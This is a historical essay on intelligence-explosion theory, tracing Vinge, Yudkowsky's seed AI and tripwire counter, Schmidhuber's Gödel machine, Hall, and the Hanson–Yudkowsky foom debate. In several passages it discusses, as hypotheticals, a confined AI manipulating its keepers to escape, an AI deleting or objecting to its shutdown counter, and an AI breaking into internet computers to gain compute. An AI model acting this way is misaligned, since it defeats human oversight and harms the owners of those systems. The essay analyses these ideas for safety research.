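Vinge thought stopping was impossible, so he did not offer the symptoms he described as a signal to stop. Even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, he wrote, work would continue. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or artistic advantage, so a country that forbids an advance ensures that someone else gets it first.

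This argument is strong against a ban by one country but weaker against a ban that every frightened government wants, because each would have a reason to comply if it could check that the others were complying. Vinge did not discuss inspection. His account suggests that it would be difficult, since the last step might be a small adjustment and much of the progress toward it might come from useful products such as networks. But he also thought that self-aware machines would probably need hardware substantially more powerful than the brain, and inspectors might be able to monitor large computers more easily than research ideas.

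Solomonoff's equations give some idea of what a partial ban might achieve. Cutting *R* from 1 to 0.01, a hundredfold reduction in spending, delays the infinity point by about 17 years, from about 4.6 years away to about 21.5. That delay could be valuable, but the model still reaches the infinity point.

Vinge was equally doubtful about the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to confine a superhuman machine so that people could use its results safely. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the captives would surely find "helpful advice" that would also set them free. Good had made a similar point in 1970 about a machine that advised its owners. Vinge thought that strict rules built into the machine would fail for the same reason as a ban. Rules tight enough to be safe would make it less capable than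 machines without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

Vinge still thought people had some influence, because they would start the process and could choose its starting conditions. He had hoped that enhancing human intelligence would be clearly safer than building an AI, but a reviewer pointed out that it could create a sinister elite. Vinge conceded that a mind built from nothing might be kinder than one descended from animals that had evolved to fight.

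## Seed AI, 1999 to 2007

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build a superhuman mind deliberately, whereas Vinge had imagined researchers stumbling on one while adjusting a program. From 1999 Yudkowsky described an AI that would start far below human level and help its programmers improve it until it could continue without them. Good's explosion began with a machine that surpassed every human, but Yudkowsky's would begin with a much less capable machine designed to improve itself.

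### The term and its first definition

In November 1999 a contributor to an online mailing list dismissed talk of a "seed AI" becoming a self-aware enemy of humanity. Yudkowsky (1999) replied, under the subject line *Re: AI*, that he had invented the term and was not worried about such an enemy either. He defined a seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its architecture, the overall arrangement of its parts. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use that intelligence to redesign itself again, continuing until it reached the limits of the available hardware or became clever enough to create nanotechnology.

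This definition doesn't specify how intelligent a seed AI must be at the start. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) answered this by comparing programmers with evolution. Evolution built very complex animal brains first and added general intelligence last. Programmers could instead begin with crude versions of all the necessary parts, which together would make a "complete but imbecilic mind", and then use whatever intelligence it showed to help build the rest.

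He warned that this was no shortcut. A weak AI would understand only small pieces of itself, so at first it would have to work on simple parts, using measures of success that the programmers gave it. Without substantial intelligence, it would never do more than an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Seed AI therefore left the hardest problem, building a general intelligence of any kind, unsolved.

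Yudkowsky thought that an AI could overtake people at programming before it matched them at everything else. He compared human programmers, who have no natural sense for code, to blind painters. An AI's designers could enable it to perceive code as directly as people see shapes. It would also never get bored, and it could carry out simple steps far faster than neurons, which he said fire at most about 200 times a second.

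Good's argument required only skill at design, but programming is just one part of designing a mind. Yudkowsky acknowledged this gap between programming and design when he wrote that an AI able to invent new algorithms might still not invent good ones.

### Programmers first, the machine later

Yudkowsky's 2002 text divides the work between people and the AI into four stages:

1. The AI contributes no more than an ordinary optimising compiler.
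2. The AI improves a handful of its own parts, but this does not noticeably speed up the project.
3. The AI takes over a significant share of the work, while almost all the progress still comes from the programmers' ideas.
4. The AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time for it.

Yudkowsky explained that the list stops there because AI researchers treated anything further as taboo. He went further anyway, writing that the AI would contribute as much as the programmers, and later more. At some point it could continue without them, because each round of improvements would make it clever enough to see the next. He called this open-ended self-improvement and wrote that "we have no idea" where that point lies, or how fast progress would be beyond it. He compared the process to a row of dominoes, where the effect of tipping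 one depends on how someone has arranged the others. He developed this argument about growth further in 2008.

A modest machine is therefore enough to start the process, but not necessarily an explosion. Years of slow, human-directed improvement might come between the two. Yudkowsky expected that an explosion would in practice require general intelligence, but he could not rule out a system exploding without it, since evolution had produced intelligence without being intelligent itself.

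Yudkowsky did not expect AI to pause for long at human level. Humans are the first species clever enough to study their own evolution, he argued, so it would be an astonishing coincidence if their level were also the upper limit of intelligence. He also noted that human ancestors took about five million years to gain a roughly sixfold increase in the relevant brain capacity, while computing power that doubled every 18 months would grow by as much in 3.9 years. The first argument is better, because a computer with six times the power is no more intelligent if nobody knows how to program it, and Yudkowsky himself thought intelligence was more a matter of software than hardware.

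Later descriptions of seed AI gave programmers a smaller role. One version of LessWrong's entry calls a seed AI the starting point for an AI that improves itself recursively. A revision defines it as an artificial general intelligence that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention", and contrasts it with programs that people improve by editing the code.

The added phrase matters to anyone watching for a seed AI. Yudkowsky defined a seed AI by the purpose for which people designed it, so a system could qualify through all four of his stages. The same system might not meet the forum's definition until its programmers had stepped aside. Anyone who waited for that moment would miss the years when the programmers and the AI worked together, which is when it would be easiest to intervene. No seed AI was known to exist, according to the entry, which at that time still listed the Singularity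 Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked, among the organisations trying to build one.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Human knowledge grows faster as it accumulates, so civilisation might already seem self-improving. Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of growth by whether whatever makes the improvements also gets better at making them.

Yudkowsky called self-improvement strong when the gains raise the intelligence of whatever is making them, and weak when they do not. Natural selection produced human ancestors with larger brains and then language, and each change made others possible, but natural selection itself did not become more intelligent. Human culture is also weak self-improvement, because the brains behind it have hardly changed. Yudkowsky knew of no example of strong self-improvement in nature.

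Suppose that a seed AI rewrites the part of itself that retrieves memories. If the programmers later make the AI more intelligent, it may rewrite that part again, and better. This second gain may or may not be large enough to produce a third. If the AI has rewritten only a few small parts of itself, the gains from its rewriting will be small compared with those from the programmers' work.

Yudkowsky argued that culture grew exponentially because human brains were already powerful when it began. A seed AI would start with very little intelligence, so its early progress could be slower than exponential and its later progress faster. He concluded that history could neither show that a hard takeoff was impossible nor provide evidence for one, and that there was no natural example of strong self-improvement to test the idea against.

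In February 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a different classification on a mailing list. Yudkowsky (2002) quoted it in his reply, *Re: Seed AI milestones*. Goertzel, who called his categories crude, used the brain to illustrate three depths of self-modification:

- **Learning on a fixed base:** the basic learning mechanisms stay as they are, as in a human brain, while higher-level methods of learning and of representing knowledge change.
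- **Adjusting the base:** the brain can add new chemical messengers or alter how its neurons conduct signals.
- **Replacing the base:** the brain can rebuild itself molecule by molecule, with entirely different structures in place of neurons.

Yudkowsky replied that learning on a fixed base seemed to match weak self-improvement, and that adjusting or replacing the base seemed to match strong self-improvement. He thought an AI adjusted its base when it deliberately changed the contents of its mind, and replaced it when it changed its source code.

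The two distinctions don't match exactly, because Goertzel classified systems by how much of themselves they can change, and Yudkowsky by whether the changes make them better at improving. The viruses that Yampolskiy described rewrite their own code without improving. A system with a fixed base might still learn much better ways to learn, which is what Good meant by type II learning. A system's access to its own source code is easier to observe than its growing skill at improvement, but it is a poor substitute for that skill as a sign of danger.

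### Controlled ascent

Yudkowsky published two long companion texts in 2001. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* described how an AI could improve itself, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described how to keep it benevolent while it did so. He wrote that a cautious forecaster and a cautious engineer should make opposite assumptions. Someone predicting a toll bridge's income should assume half the expected number of drivers will use it, while the engineer should assume ten times as many, most of them in heavy trucks. He argued that people designing safeguards for AI should likewise plan for a takeoff that lasts weeks or hours and leaves no time for human help. He also thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely course.

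He particularly worried that an AI might become capable of takeoff before its programmers had finished teaching it to be benevolent. Its capacity for takeoff would depend on its computing power and its skill at rewriting its own code, neither of which is connected to good intentions. He therefore proposed a "controlled ascent", in which the AI would slow down while the programmers caught up.

In a primitive system this required only ordinary programming. A counter would record each improvement, such as a new rule, a better setting or a discovery. Yudkowsky imagined a system that normally made 1,000 improvements a day. If it made 50,000 within 24 hours, it would alert its programmers, save its state and shut down. It would check the total after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour.

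This version has an obvious gap, since a system that ran at forty times its normal pace every day would never set it off. Yudkowsky preferred to count the improvements made since a programmer had last confirmed that all was well. He suggested a series of responses:

| Improvements since the last confirmation | Response |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The system sends the programmers an early alert. |
| 50,000 | It stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers. |
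| 51,000 | It saves its state and shuts down. |
| 51,050 | In a somewhat more intelligent AI, separate code forces a shutdown if the AI has not shut itself down. |

The gap between 50,000 and 51,000 allows for automatic learning after the system has stopped trying to improve. If the programmers went away for two weeks, a system working at its normal pace would make about 14,000 improvements, enough to trigger an early alert but far too few to trigger a stop.

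This was a complete alarm condition, which neither Good nor Vinge had offered. Yudkowsky recommended the counter for every system that improved itself recursively, even one as simple as Eurisko. He thought Eurisko had run with no safeguard except the impossibility of a hard takeoff. He expected almost every alarm to be false, but he thought it useful to make sure that programmers did not leave a system running overnight and find it unrecognisable in the morning.

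He admitted that the counter would miss a few exceptionally good improvements, and that an AI might reach general intelligence before it had made 50,000 improvements. The confirmations are another weakness, because he allowed for programmers repeatedly confirming 10,000 improvements an hour to keep a system running. No one could examine nearly three improvements a second, so programmers could confirm only that the system still seemed all right, and a takeoff that looked like good progress might never trigger the alarm.

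A more intelligent AI, however, might mistake the counter for a bug and delete it, or notice that something had switched it off for eight hours and object. Yudkowsky concluded that past a certain level the AI would have to agree with the safeguard. His AI would value self-improvement as a way to become more benevolent. Steve Omohundro later argued similarly that many kinds of AI would want to improve themselves to achieve their goals. Yudkowsky's programmers would teach the AI that too much improvement without guidance could make it less benevolent. In his example, the value the AI placed on further long-term growth would fall from +1,000 to −100 at the first threshold and to −10,000 at the second. The AI would stop of its own accord and keep the improvements it had already made.

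This works only if the programmers have already given the AI the right goals and persuaded it that it can be mistaken. They might have failed to do so in the system that most needed stopping. Yudkowsky accepted this limit and didn't think force would help. He wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

Yudkowsky also wanted any slowdown to be short, so that a less careful project could not overtake the careful one, and he opposed regulation because he expected officials to choose rules that would not work. If a project was in the middle of a hard takeoff, he wanted it to call a specialist whom the Singularity Institute hoped to employ. The specialist was to tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky, because the news might cause a worldwide panic. A handful of people would thus have decided on behalf of everyone after the counter set off the alarm, without anybody outside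 the project knowing about it.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-improving machine that would need no programmer to approve its changes, because it would first have to prove that each one was useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. Schmidhuber's short account in *2006* (2007) lists what its software contains at the start:

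- axioms, or basic statements, that describe the hardware, the software itself and whatever its makers know about its surroundings
- a utility function, which is a formula for measuring success and can be anything the user chooses
- a proof searcher, which systematically generates pairs consisting of a proof and a program

The machine begins with some ordinary method of solving problems. Meanwhile, a proof searcher looks for a proof that using a particular program to rewrite the machine's software would increase the machine's utility. When it finds one, the machine runs the program, which may change any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

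*Gödel Machines* (2003) claims that each such rewrite is the best available overall, so the machine can't get stuck with a small gain that blocks a larger one. This is because the proof must also show that making the change now is better than continuing to search for an alternative. Eurisko tried out changes to its control loop and produced bugs, whereas a Gödel machine would have to prove that such an edit was worthwhile before making it.

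This protection limits the machine to changes it can prove useful, but most improvements to real programs come from trying something and measuring the result. Schmidhuber acknowledged the limit, at least for changes that make the machine faster. He added in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that if no provably useful and globally optimal rewrite exists, people will not find one either. That may be true, but people can adopt a change that works without first proving that it will.

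The value of the proof also depends on the axioms and the utility function. If the axioms misdescribe the machine's surroundings, the machine may prove that a harmful change will help. If the user chooses a bad goal, the machine will pursue it more and more effectively, just as Samuel's draughts program would have learned to give its pieces away if it had been given the wrong goal. LessWrong calls the Gödel machine a rigorous specification for a seed AI, and the machine does fit the forum's phrase "without human intervention". But it is less like the system Yudkowsky described, whose programmers stay involved for years and can still correct its goals.

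### Can any mind improve itself without limit?

By 2007, researchers had spent half a century trying to build programs that kept learning and improving, and each program had stalled. Many concluded that unlimited self-improvement was an illusion, the "bootstrap fallacy". The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall examined this view in *Self-improving AI* (2007). He asked whether a mind can improve itself without limit once it reaches a certain level of ability, which he called universality, and whether even humans have reached that level.

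The answer does not follow from the possibility of human-level AI or from its speed. People might build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine might build another, without either being able to build anything more intelligent. Hall calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run 1,000 times as fast on hardware of the same price. It could read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks, but it might still be unable to learn certain things however long it tried.

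Hall gave three main reasons for doubt. First, animals learn, but chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and people may have a similar limit. Second, the programs that came closest to open-ended learning had stopped making progress. Third, any system that learns quickly has to favour some kinds of explanation over others, which makes it worse at learning anything those explanations don't fit.

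Hall answered mainly by pointing to science. An individual scientist has a limited memory, grows old and may cling to a mistaken idea, but other scientists can try different approaches, and Hall saw no upper limit to what they could learn together. He argued that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that imitates the whole scientific community. He also pointed to evolution, which he thought should have stalled at single-celled life if every search for better designs eventually stops finding them. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible.

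The history of science is good evidence that learning can continue for a long time. It is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because Yudkowsky himself gives the growth of knowledge as an example of weak self-improvement. It can't show what would happen if each discovery also made the discoverer more intelligent, or whether such gains would eventually run out.

Hall expected a slower takeoff than Vinge had feared. He thought AIs could improve themselves without limit only once there was a community of them at the level of research scientists. Even with a complete theory of the mind, he argued, engineers would need years to turn it into working software. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That part of his argument has held up poorly, since programming became one of the first skilled jobs in which people used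 AI widely.

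## The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Hall had argued that a mind could keep improving itself without limit. In 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated whether such improvement would accelerate so much that one project could leave everyone else behind. They answered each other in a long series of posts on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange as a book.

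Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented change and risk, that it would probably arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about how likely it was that a single AI, written by programmers, would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

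### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. He pointed out that tools often help people improve other tools, and that sometimes these relationships form a loop. UberTool has found a set of tools that improve one another unusually well. It spends millions improving them, uses each better tool to work on the rest, and keeps the important results secret. It plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries and, in effect, "take over the world".

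Hanson asked his readers what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Bursts of mutual improvement do happen, but he thought they usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson then offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that people should use computers to think and work better, which would include building better computer tools. He led a skilled team in this work for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, decades before most people had heard of them. Hanson thought that if a small group could ever pull far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, this group was the best candidate. But Engelbart lost most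 of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Even while the team was together, its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, including at making tools.

Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea, and he doubted that travelling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped him much. Most tools need a few big insights and "thousands of small insights", and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A company that works in secret cuts itself off from that community. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to succeed with a plan that looked so doubtful for UberTool.

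One failure can't show that every such plan will fail, and a shortage of money may partly explain Engelbart's. The argument about small insights is stronger, because it also applies to a well-funded project. It would be much weaker, though, if an AI could produce thousands of small insights by itself.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the winner of any race gets ahead. The lead grows if success depends on a few crucial choices or if early wins make later ones easier. It shrinks if rivals can copy one another, buy from one another or use the same standards. He thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than earlier changes mainly because knowledge had begun to leak more easily, and he took this as a good sign. Yudkowsky accepted every condition and added several more. He paid most attention to how differently the competitors are designed, how quickly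 a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work, and how far early wins build on themselves. He thought these factors explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

### Past growth as a guide

Hanson also drew on the long history of growth. He counted perhaps four times when a new and much faster kind of growth appeared with little warning: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He estimated from this pattern that another such change was perhaps already overdue, and would be substantially overdue in a century. He estimated that the change would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to every month.

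Hanson forecast fast progress, since an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. But he was describing growth across an economy of many people and firms, whereas Yudkowsky had in mind a single machine.

Yudkowsky objected that a trend is a poor guide once its causes change. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Human engineers produced that trend, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. If minds that thought a million times faster took over the engineering, he would expect faster progress, though he could not say how much faster. He wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if progress slowed instead.

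Hanson replied by testing Yudkowsky's theory against history. Yudkowsky had argued that the rare changes to the process of improvement itself matter most, such as sex in evolution, or writing and science in human history. Hanson reasoned that if so, growth should have jumped when each of these appeared. Writing did arrive at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect. Hanson suspected that industry had needed networks of specialists, which could form only when the economy was large and dense enough. He also looked at five landmarks in the fossil record and found that perhaps two fitted the theory.

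Yudkowsky answered that population and output are poor measures of how well a process finds new designs. Suppose a new kind of wolf is 20 per cent better at hunting but needs 10 per cent more energy. It may replace the old kind, but the same supply of prey will feed fewer wolves, even though evolution has found a better hunter.

The example is a fair warning about the measurements, but it left Yudkowsky with little historical evidence for his own view. Hanson told him that if he could not connect his ideas to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to. He also asked why a future change to the process of improvement should cause a great acceleration if past changes of that kind had not.

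### Improvement that feeds back on the improver

Yudkowsky's main argument was that history contains almost no strong self-improvement, in which the gains also improve the process that produces them. An AI that could rewrite its own design would improve in this way, so he expected it to grow quite differently from evolution or human culture.

He illustrated the difference with a wheelbarrow. A labourer who pushes it at a constant speed covers the same distance every minute. If the wheelbarrow's speed were proportional to the distance it had already travelled, that distance would grow exponentially.

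Yudkowsky used the example of an optimising compiler that runs on its own code to show that feedback alone does not produce unlimited gains. Suppose the first pass lets the compiler do 20 per cent more work in the same time, and it uses the extra time to look for further savings. The total gain rises to 24 per cent, then 24.8 per cent, but never passes 25 per cent, because each new gain is only a fifth of the one before. If each gain were nine-tenths of the one before, the total would approach 200 per cent. If each were at least as large as the one before, the total would grow without limit.

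Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called *k*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For self-improvement, *k* is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Eurisko, Lenat's program that rewrote its own rules, had stalled because its improvements led to too few new ones.

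Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's failure in the same way. A mouse made some work easier, but the hard part of inventing a better computer tool happened in Engelbart's brain, which none of his tools improved. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of writing work that went into struggling with the typewriter, a tool he expected to make writers 20 per cent better would make them only 2 per cent better. Yudkowsky added that "we would have had a situation on our hands" if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

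Yudkowsky had suggested that modern computers made office workers only 10 per cent more productive, which Hanson found hard to believe. Yudkowsky replied that only gains that people could put back into making better tools mattered for his argument. Hanson then questioned the special place Yudkowsky gave to the brain. He saw no reason to call only changes to the mind recursive, since many inventions widen the range of things people can change, and each makes further growth possible.

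Yudkowsky's explanation shows how Engelbart could have failed even if self-improving AI would succeed, but it does not show that the AI would succeed. Hanson pointed out that a machine may be able to change every part of itself without the wisdom to make useful changes. Yudkowsky agreed that a weak AI would be in this position and compared it to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky tried to define feedback more precisely with an example about money. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys one bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the payments. His income rises once, to $100,500, and then stays there. For his income to grow exponentially, he must keep using the payments to buy more bonds. Yudkowsky's test for strong feedback was whether a $10,000 windfall would keep raising the man's income.

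Yudkowsky applied the test to the chip maker Intel, whose engineers already used computers to design computers. He guessed that if they received sealed computers from ten years in the future, chips might double in power every 17 months instead of every 18, so the feedback was weak. A reader replied that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a computer from 1998, and Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old computers together. He admitted that he did not work at Intel and was guessing, so the example illustrates his test better than it supports his conclusion.

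### Four growth curves

The size of the feedback makes a large difference. The following example illustrates this with made-up numbers, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky used it. Let *y* be a system's ability, which starts at 1, and let *y′* be its rate of increase per year. In all four cases below, *y′* starts at 0.5.

| What drives the improvement | Equation | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
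|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant outside effort | *y′* = 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Feedback with diminishing returns | *y′* = 0.5√*y* | 1.56 | 2.25 | about 12 |
| Proportional feedback | *y′* = 0.5*y* | 1.65 | 2.72 | about 148 |
| Stronger feedback | *y′* = 0.5*y*² | 2 | infinite | no value |

With constant outside effort, people improve the system by the same amount every year, however good it becomes. With diminishing returns, a better system contributes more to its own improvement, but a system four times as able improves only twice as fast. With proportional feedback, it improves four times as fast, in the way that money grows at compound interest. With the stronger feedback, it improves 16 times as fast. Solomonoff's 1985 equation also contained a squared term, which is why it reached infinity on a particular date.

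Hanson and Yudkowsky could both accept this arithmetic. They disagreed about which curve is right for an AI that works on itself. Early results would be a poor way to settle this, because after one year all four systems have reached a level between 1.5 and 2.

Yudkowsky thought that natural selection had improved the brains of human ancestors at a roughly constant or rising rate, and that human knowledge had grown at least exponentially even though human brains had stayed the same. He argued that knowledge should have grown even faster if brains had been improving too. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he imagined that chip designers were themselves programs running on the chips they designed. If the chips doubled in speed after 18 months, the designers would think twice as fast and need only nine months for the next doubling, then four and a half for the one after that. Continued indefinitely,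 these intervals add up to three years, by which time the speed would be infinite.

He called this scenario unrealistic because the laws of physics limit how fast a computer can be. Hanson objected that the scenario left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest economic models of growth. He also pointed out that growth need not accelerate when several things help one another grow. In the row for diminishing returns, for example, the system keeps improving but its percentage growth falls every year.

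That row is also a problem for Yudkowsky's best-known claim, that a process turned on itself should either die out or explode. He thought a gradual takeoff would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he considered this very unlikely. The claim fits a uranium pile with a constant *k*, where only a value of exactly 1 keeps the reaction steady. But *k* may change as a system improves. In this simple model, the square root could be replaced by any power of *y* between 0 and 1 and the system would still neither stop nor explode, so a wide range of laws would allow a gradual takeoff.

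Yudkowsky answered arguments about diminishing returns by pointing to evolution. If each further step in intelligence had required exponentially more effort, natural selection should have needed exponentially more time for each step towards human beings, and apparently it did not. This is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns below human level, but much weaker evidence about higher levels, where nobody has observed any returns. He also thought that an AI would improve in jumps, with bottlenecks and sudden discoveries, and that feedback would magnify each of them. That makes smooth progress less likely, but uneven progress could still take decades.

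### A sudden gain in computing power

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI makes such a jump by acquiring more computing power, without any new idea about intelligence. The AI runs on a thousand processors and is improving itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned will take another fifty years. It then breaks into poorly protected computers across the internet, or earns enough money to rent a great many. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made the AI improve only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five.

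He thought the effect could go further, and again compared the AI to uranium. Adding uranium to a pile gives each neutron more atoms to hit before it escapes, so *k* can rise above 1 even though the material is the same. Similarly, an improvement to the AI's code would now take effect on far more computers, and might lead to more new improvements than it would have earlier.

The comparison works only if a lack of computing power was holding the AI back. If it had run out of good ideas, or had to wait for experimental results, extra computers might help it finish planned work sooner without making later improvements easier to find. In the example with diminishing returns, improving ten times as fast would bring the level after ten years to 676 instead of about 12, but percentage growth would still fall every year. Even without an explosion, an AI might gain a decisive lead. A project that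 reached 676 while its rivals reached 12 would be far ahead, provided they could not copy its methods or rent the same computers. Hanson's question about who shares the gains therefore matters whichever curve is right.

### The 2011 debate and the 2013 paper

Dai and Crowley's guide to the exchange on LessWrong, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, records that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the same themes in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. The book includes a transcript, a long summary by Kaj Sotala and Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

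Hanson complained in 2008 that descriptions of a hard takeoff were vague by the standards of economists who study growth. In a 2013 report that partly answered this complaint, Yudkowsky took Good's idea of machines that build better machines and asked what return such a machine would get from investing its thinking in becoming a better thinker. It might use that thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better methods. He proposed that each side write down the return curves it had in mind and say which ones the historical evidence ruled out.

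Human brain size is an example of how difficult that evidence is to interpret. Human ancestors' brains grew several times larger over a few million years, but Yudkowsky suggested in *New report*, his announcement of the paper, that the added size alone may not explain human intelligence. A larger brain has drawbacks, so evolution favours one only if the extra tissue is useful enough to outweigh them. The growth is therefore evidence that extra tissue had become more useful, presumably because the wiring had improved. If he is right, we can't work out from fossil skulls how much intelligence a given amount of extra brain would add.

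Yudkowsky left many of his questions open and hoped that economists would work on them. The economist Bryan Caplan was unconvinced by the book. Writing for Econlib (2013), he argued that clever people do not become steadily cleverer, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. A reader replied that people cannot edit their brains as a machine could edit its code, and that a process may level off far above human ability. Both points are reasonable, and they leave Caplan with a good argument against endless growth but a weaker one against a machine that greatly surpasses people.

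Researchers still disagree about the feedback. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes some who expect AI systems that do AI research to produce ever better researchers, and others who expect the need to design and make hardware to slow the process down. Forethought considers whether better software could sustain an intelligence explosion with a fixed amount of hardware. This question is narrower than the one Hanson and Yudkowsky debated, and easier for researchers to connect to measurements.

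### What each side conceded

Hanson accepted that his history of growth was only a rough guide. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern broke, Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that it would not roughly continue. He also agreed that, other things being equal, inventions that improve the process of invention are probably more powerful than others, but he denied that this effect was strong enough to support Yudkowsky's conclusion.

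In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky wrote that economists treat new inventions as something that arrives from outside their models, and he challenged readers to correct him. Hanson and another reader pointed him to a large literature on where innovation comes from, including a 1998 paper by Martin Weitzman on how new ideas grow out of combinations of old ones. Yudkowsky replied that he retracted his words and had started reading. In the same post, he also conceded that farming had been a watershed in human history, although he had not been thinking of it when he first listed the great innovations.

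In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky conceded that most AIs would not take off, and that a system working on itself could progress more slowly than one that people improved from outside if each round of improvement brought too small a return. He did not claim that he could predict the speed of a takeoff, and he told Hanson that he might have to give up his own theory if a simpler one explained the same history.

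## Signs of a hard takeoff that each side named

Yudkowsky would not predict how long a takeoff would last, and Hanson thought the kind Yudkowsky feared would almost certainly never happen. But in their debate, both described signs that people should expect to see if one of them was right. Such a sign is useful as a warning only if someone who can act on it can see it in time.

### An AI that can rewrite the textbook

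Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump in progress when an AI became able to do AI theory, the research into how to build AI. He thought the AI would have to be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook, and not just its own code. A compiler can speed up its own code without understanding why it works, but an AI that could improve the textbook would understand the ideas behind its own design and so could improve those as well.

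Yudkowsky guessed, without much confidence, that an AI would become capable of strong self-improvement when it could handle roughly what a human mind handles. He also allowed that an AI might reach this point during a cascade of improvements that had started at a more primitive level. In a list of his positions near the end of his published debate with Hanson, he wrote that strong self-improvement would start by the time a mind could write its own AI textbooks, and probably considerably earlier. In 2013 he described the minimum conditions for starting a foom as a great open uncertainty, but thought that Good's ultraintelligent machine was far above what was necessary.

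The textbook test is easy to understand, and experts could judge the result. But by Yudkowsky's own account, an AI would probably pass it after the takeoff had begun.

### Two years in secret

Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to all-powerful in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that a week is a long time for a computer. A 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week, and about 10¹⁷ in two years. He thought that a foom, if it happened, would be fast by human standards, but that his argument would still hold if it took two years. He also expected programmers to need some years to bring the AI to the critical point.

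Hanson pointed out that if people noticed a two-year foom after one year, they would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". If he was right, even a fairly slow takeoff might give no warning to anyone outside the project.

Yudkowsky told readers not to count on having time to react, and again used a nuclear comparison. A mass of plutonium is "prompt critical" when the neutrons released at the instant each atom splits can sustain the reaction without the slower ones that follow. Its neutron output can then double in a tenth of a second even if *k* is only 1.0006. That is alarming mainly because each generation of neutrons is so short, since a doubling at that *k* takes about 1,155 generations. If each generation of AI needed a three-month training run, the same doubling would take almost 300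 years. Cycle length is therefore as important a sign as the size of each gain, and people who run an AI project can measure how long their cycles take.

### Outcomes that Yudkowsky ruled out

Yudkowsky described three courses that AI might take. In the one he feared most, programmers who only partly understood intelligence would build a mind less clever than themselves but much faster. It would improve itself to the level of a very clever person, come to understand intelligence, and then accelerate. In the second, the AI would be poor at changing itself, and programmers would push it smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this less likely and said it would count somewhat against his view. In the third, programmers with a deep understanding of intelligence would build an AI that made only changes it could prove safe.

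The first two courses could look alike to an outsider for a long time, since both might produce a steadily improving AI that is still less able than most people. They differ in who does the improving, which the programmers would know better than anyone else.

He also named outcomes that should not happen if his analysis was correct. A self-modifying AI should not improve from stupidity to the level of a very clever person and then stop. People should also not be able to push an AI somewhat beyond human ability and see it continue to improve smoothly, without an explosion. These predictions make his theory easier to test, but they are no use as warnings, because people can find out whether an AI will stop at the level of a very clever person only by letting it get there.

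He ruled out a third outcome that could be visible much earlier. In it, many specialised AIs would trade skills and improve together, while none surpassed a human being overall. He argued that a job such as biological research draws on so many abilities that an AI able to do it could learn many other jobs. He compared a mind that could do only one such job to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

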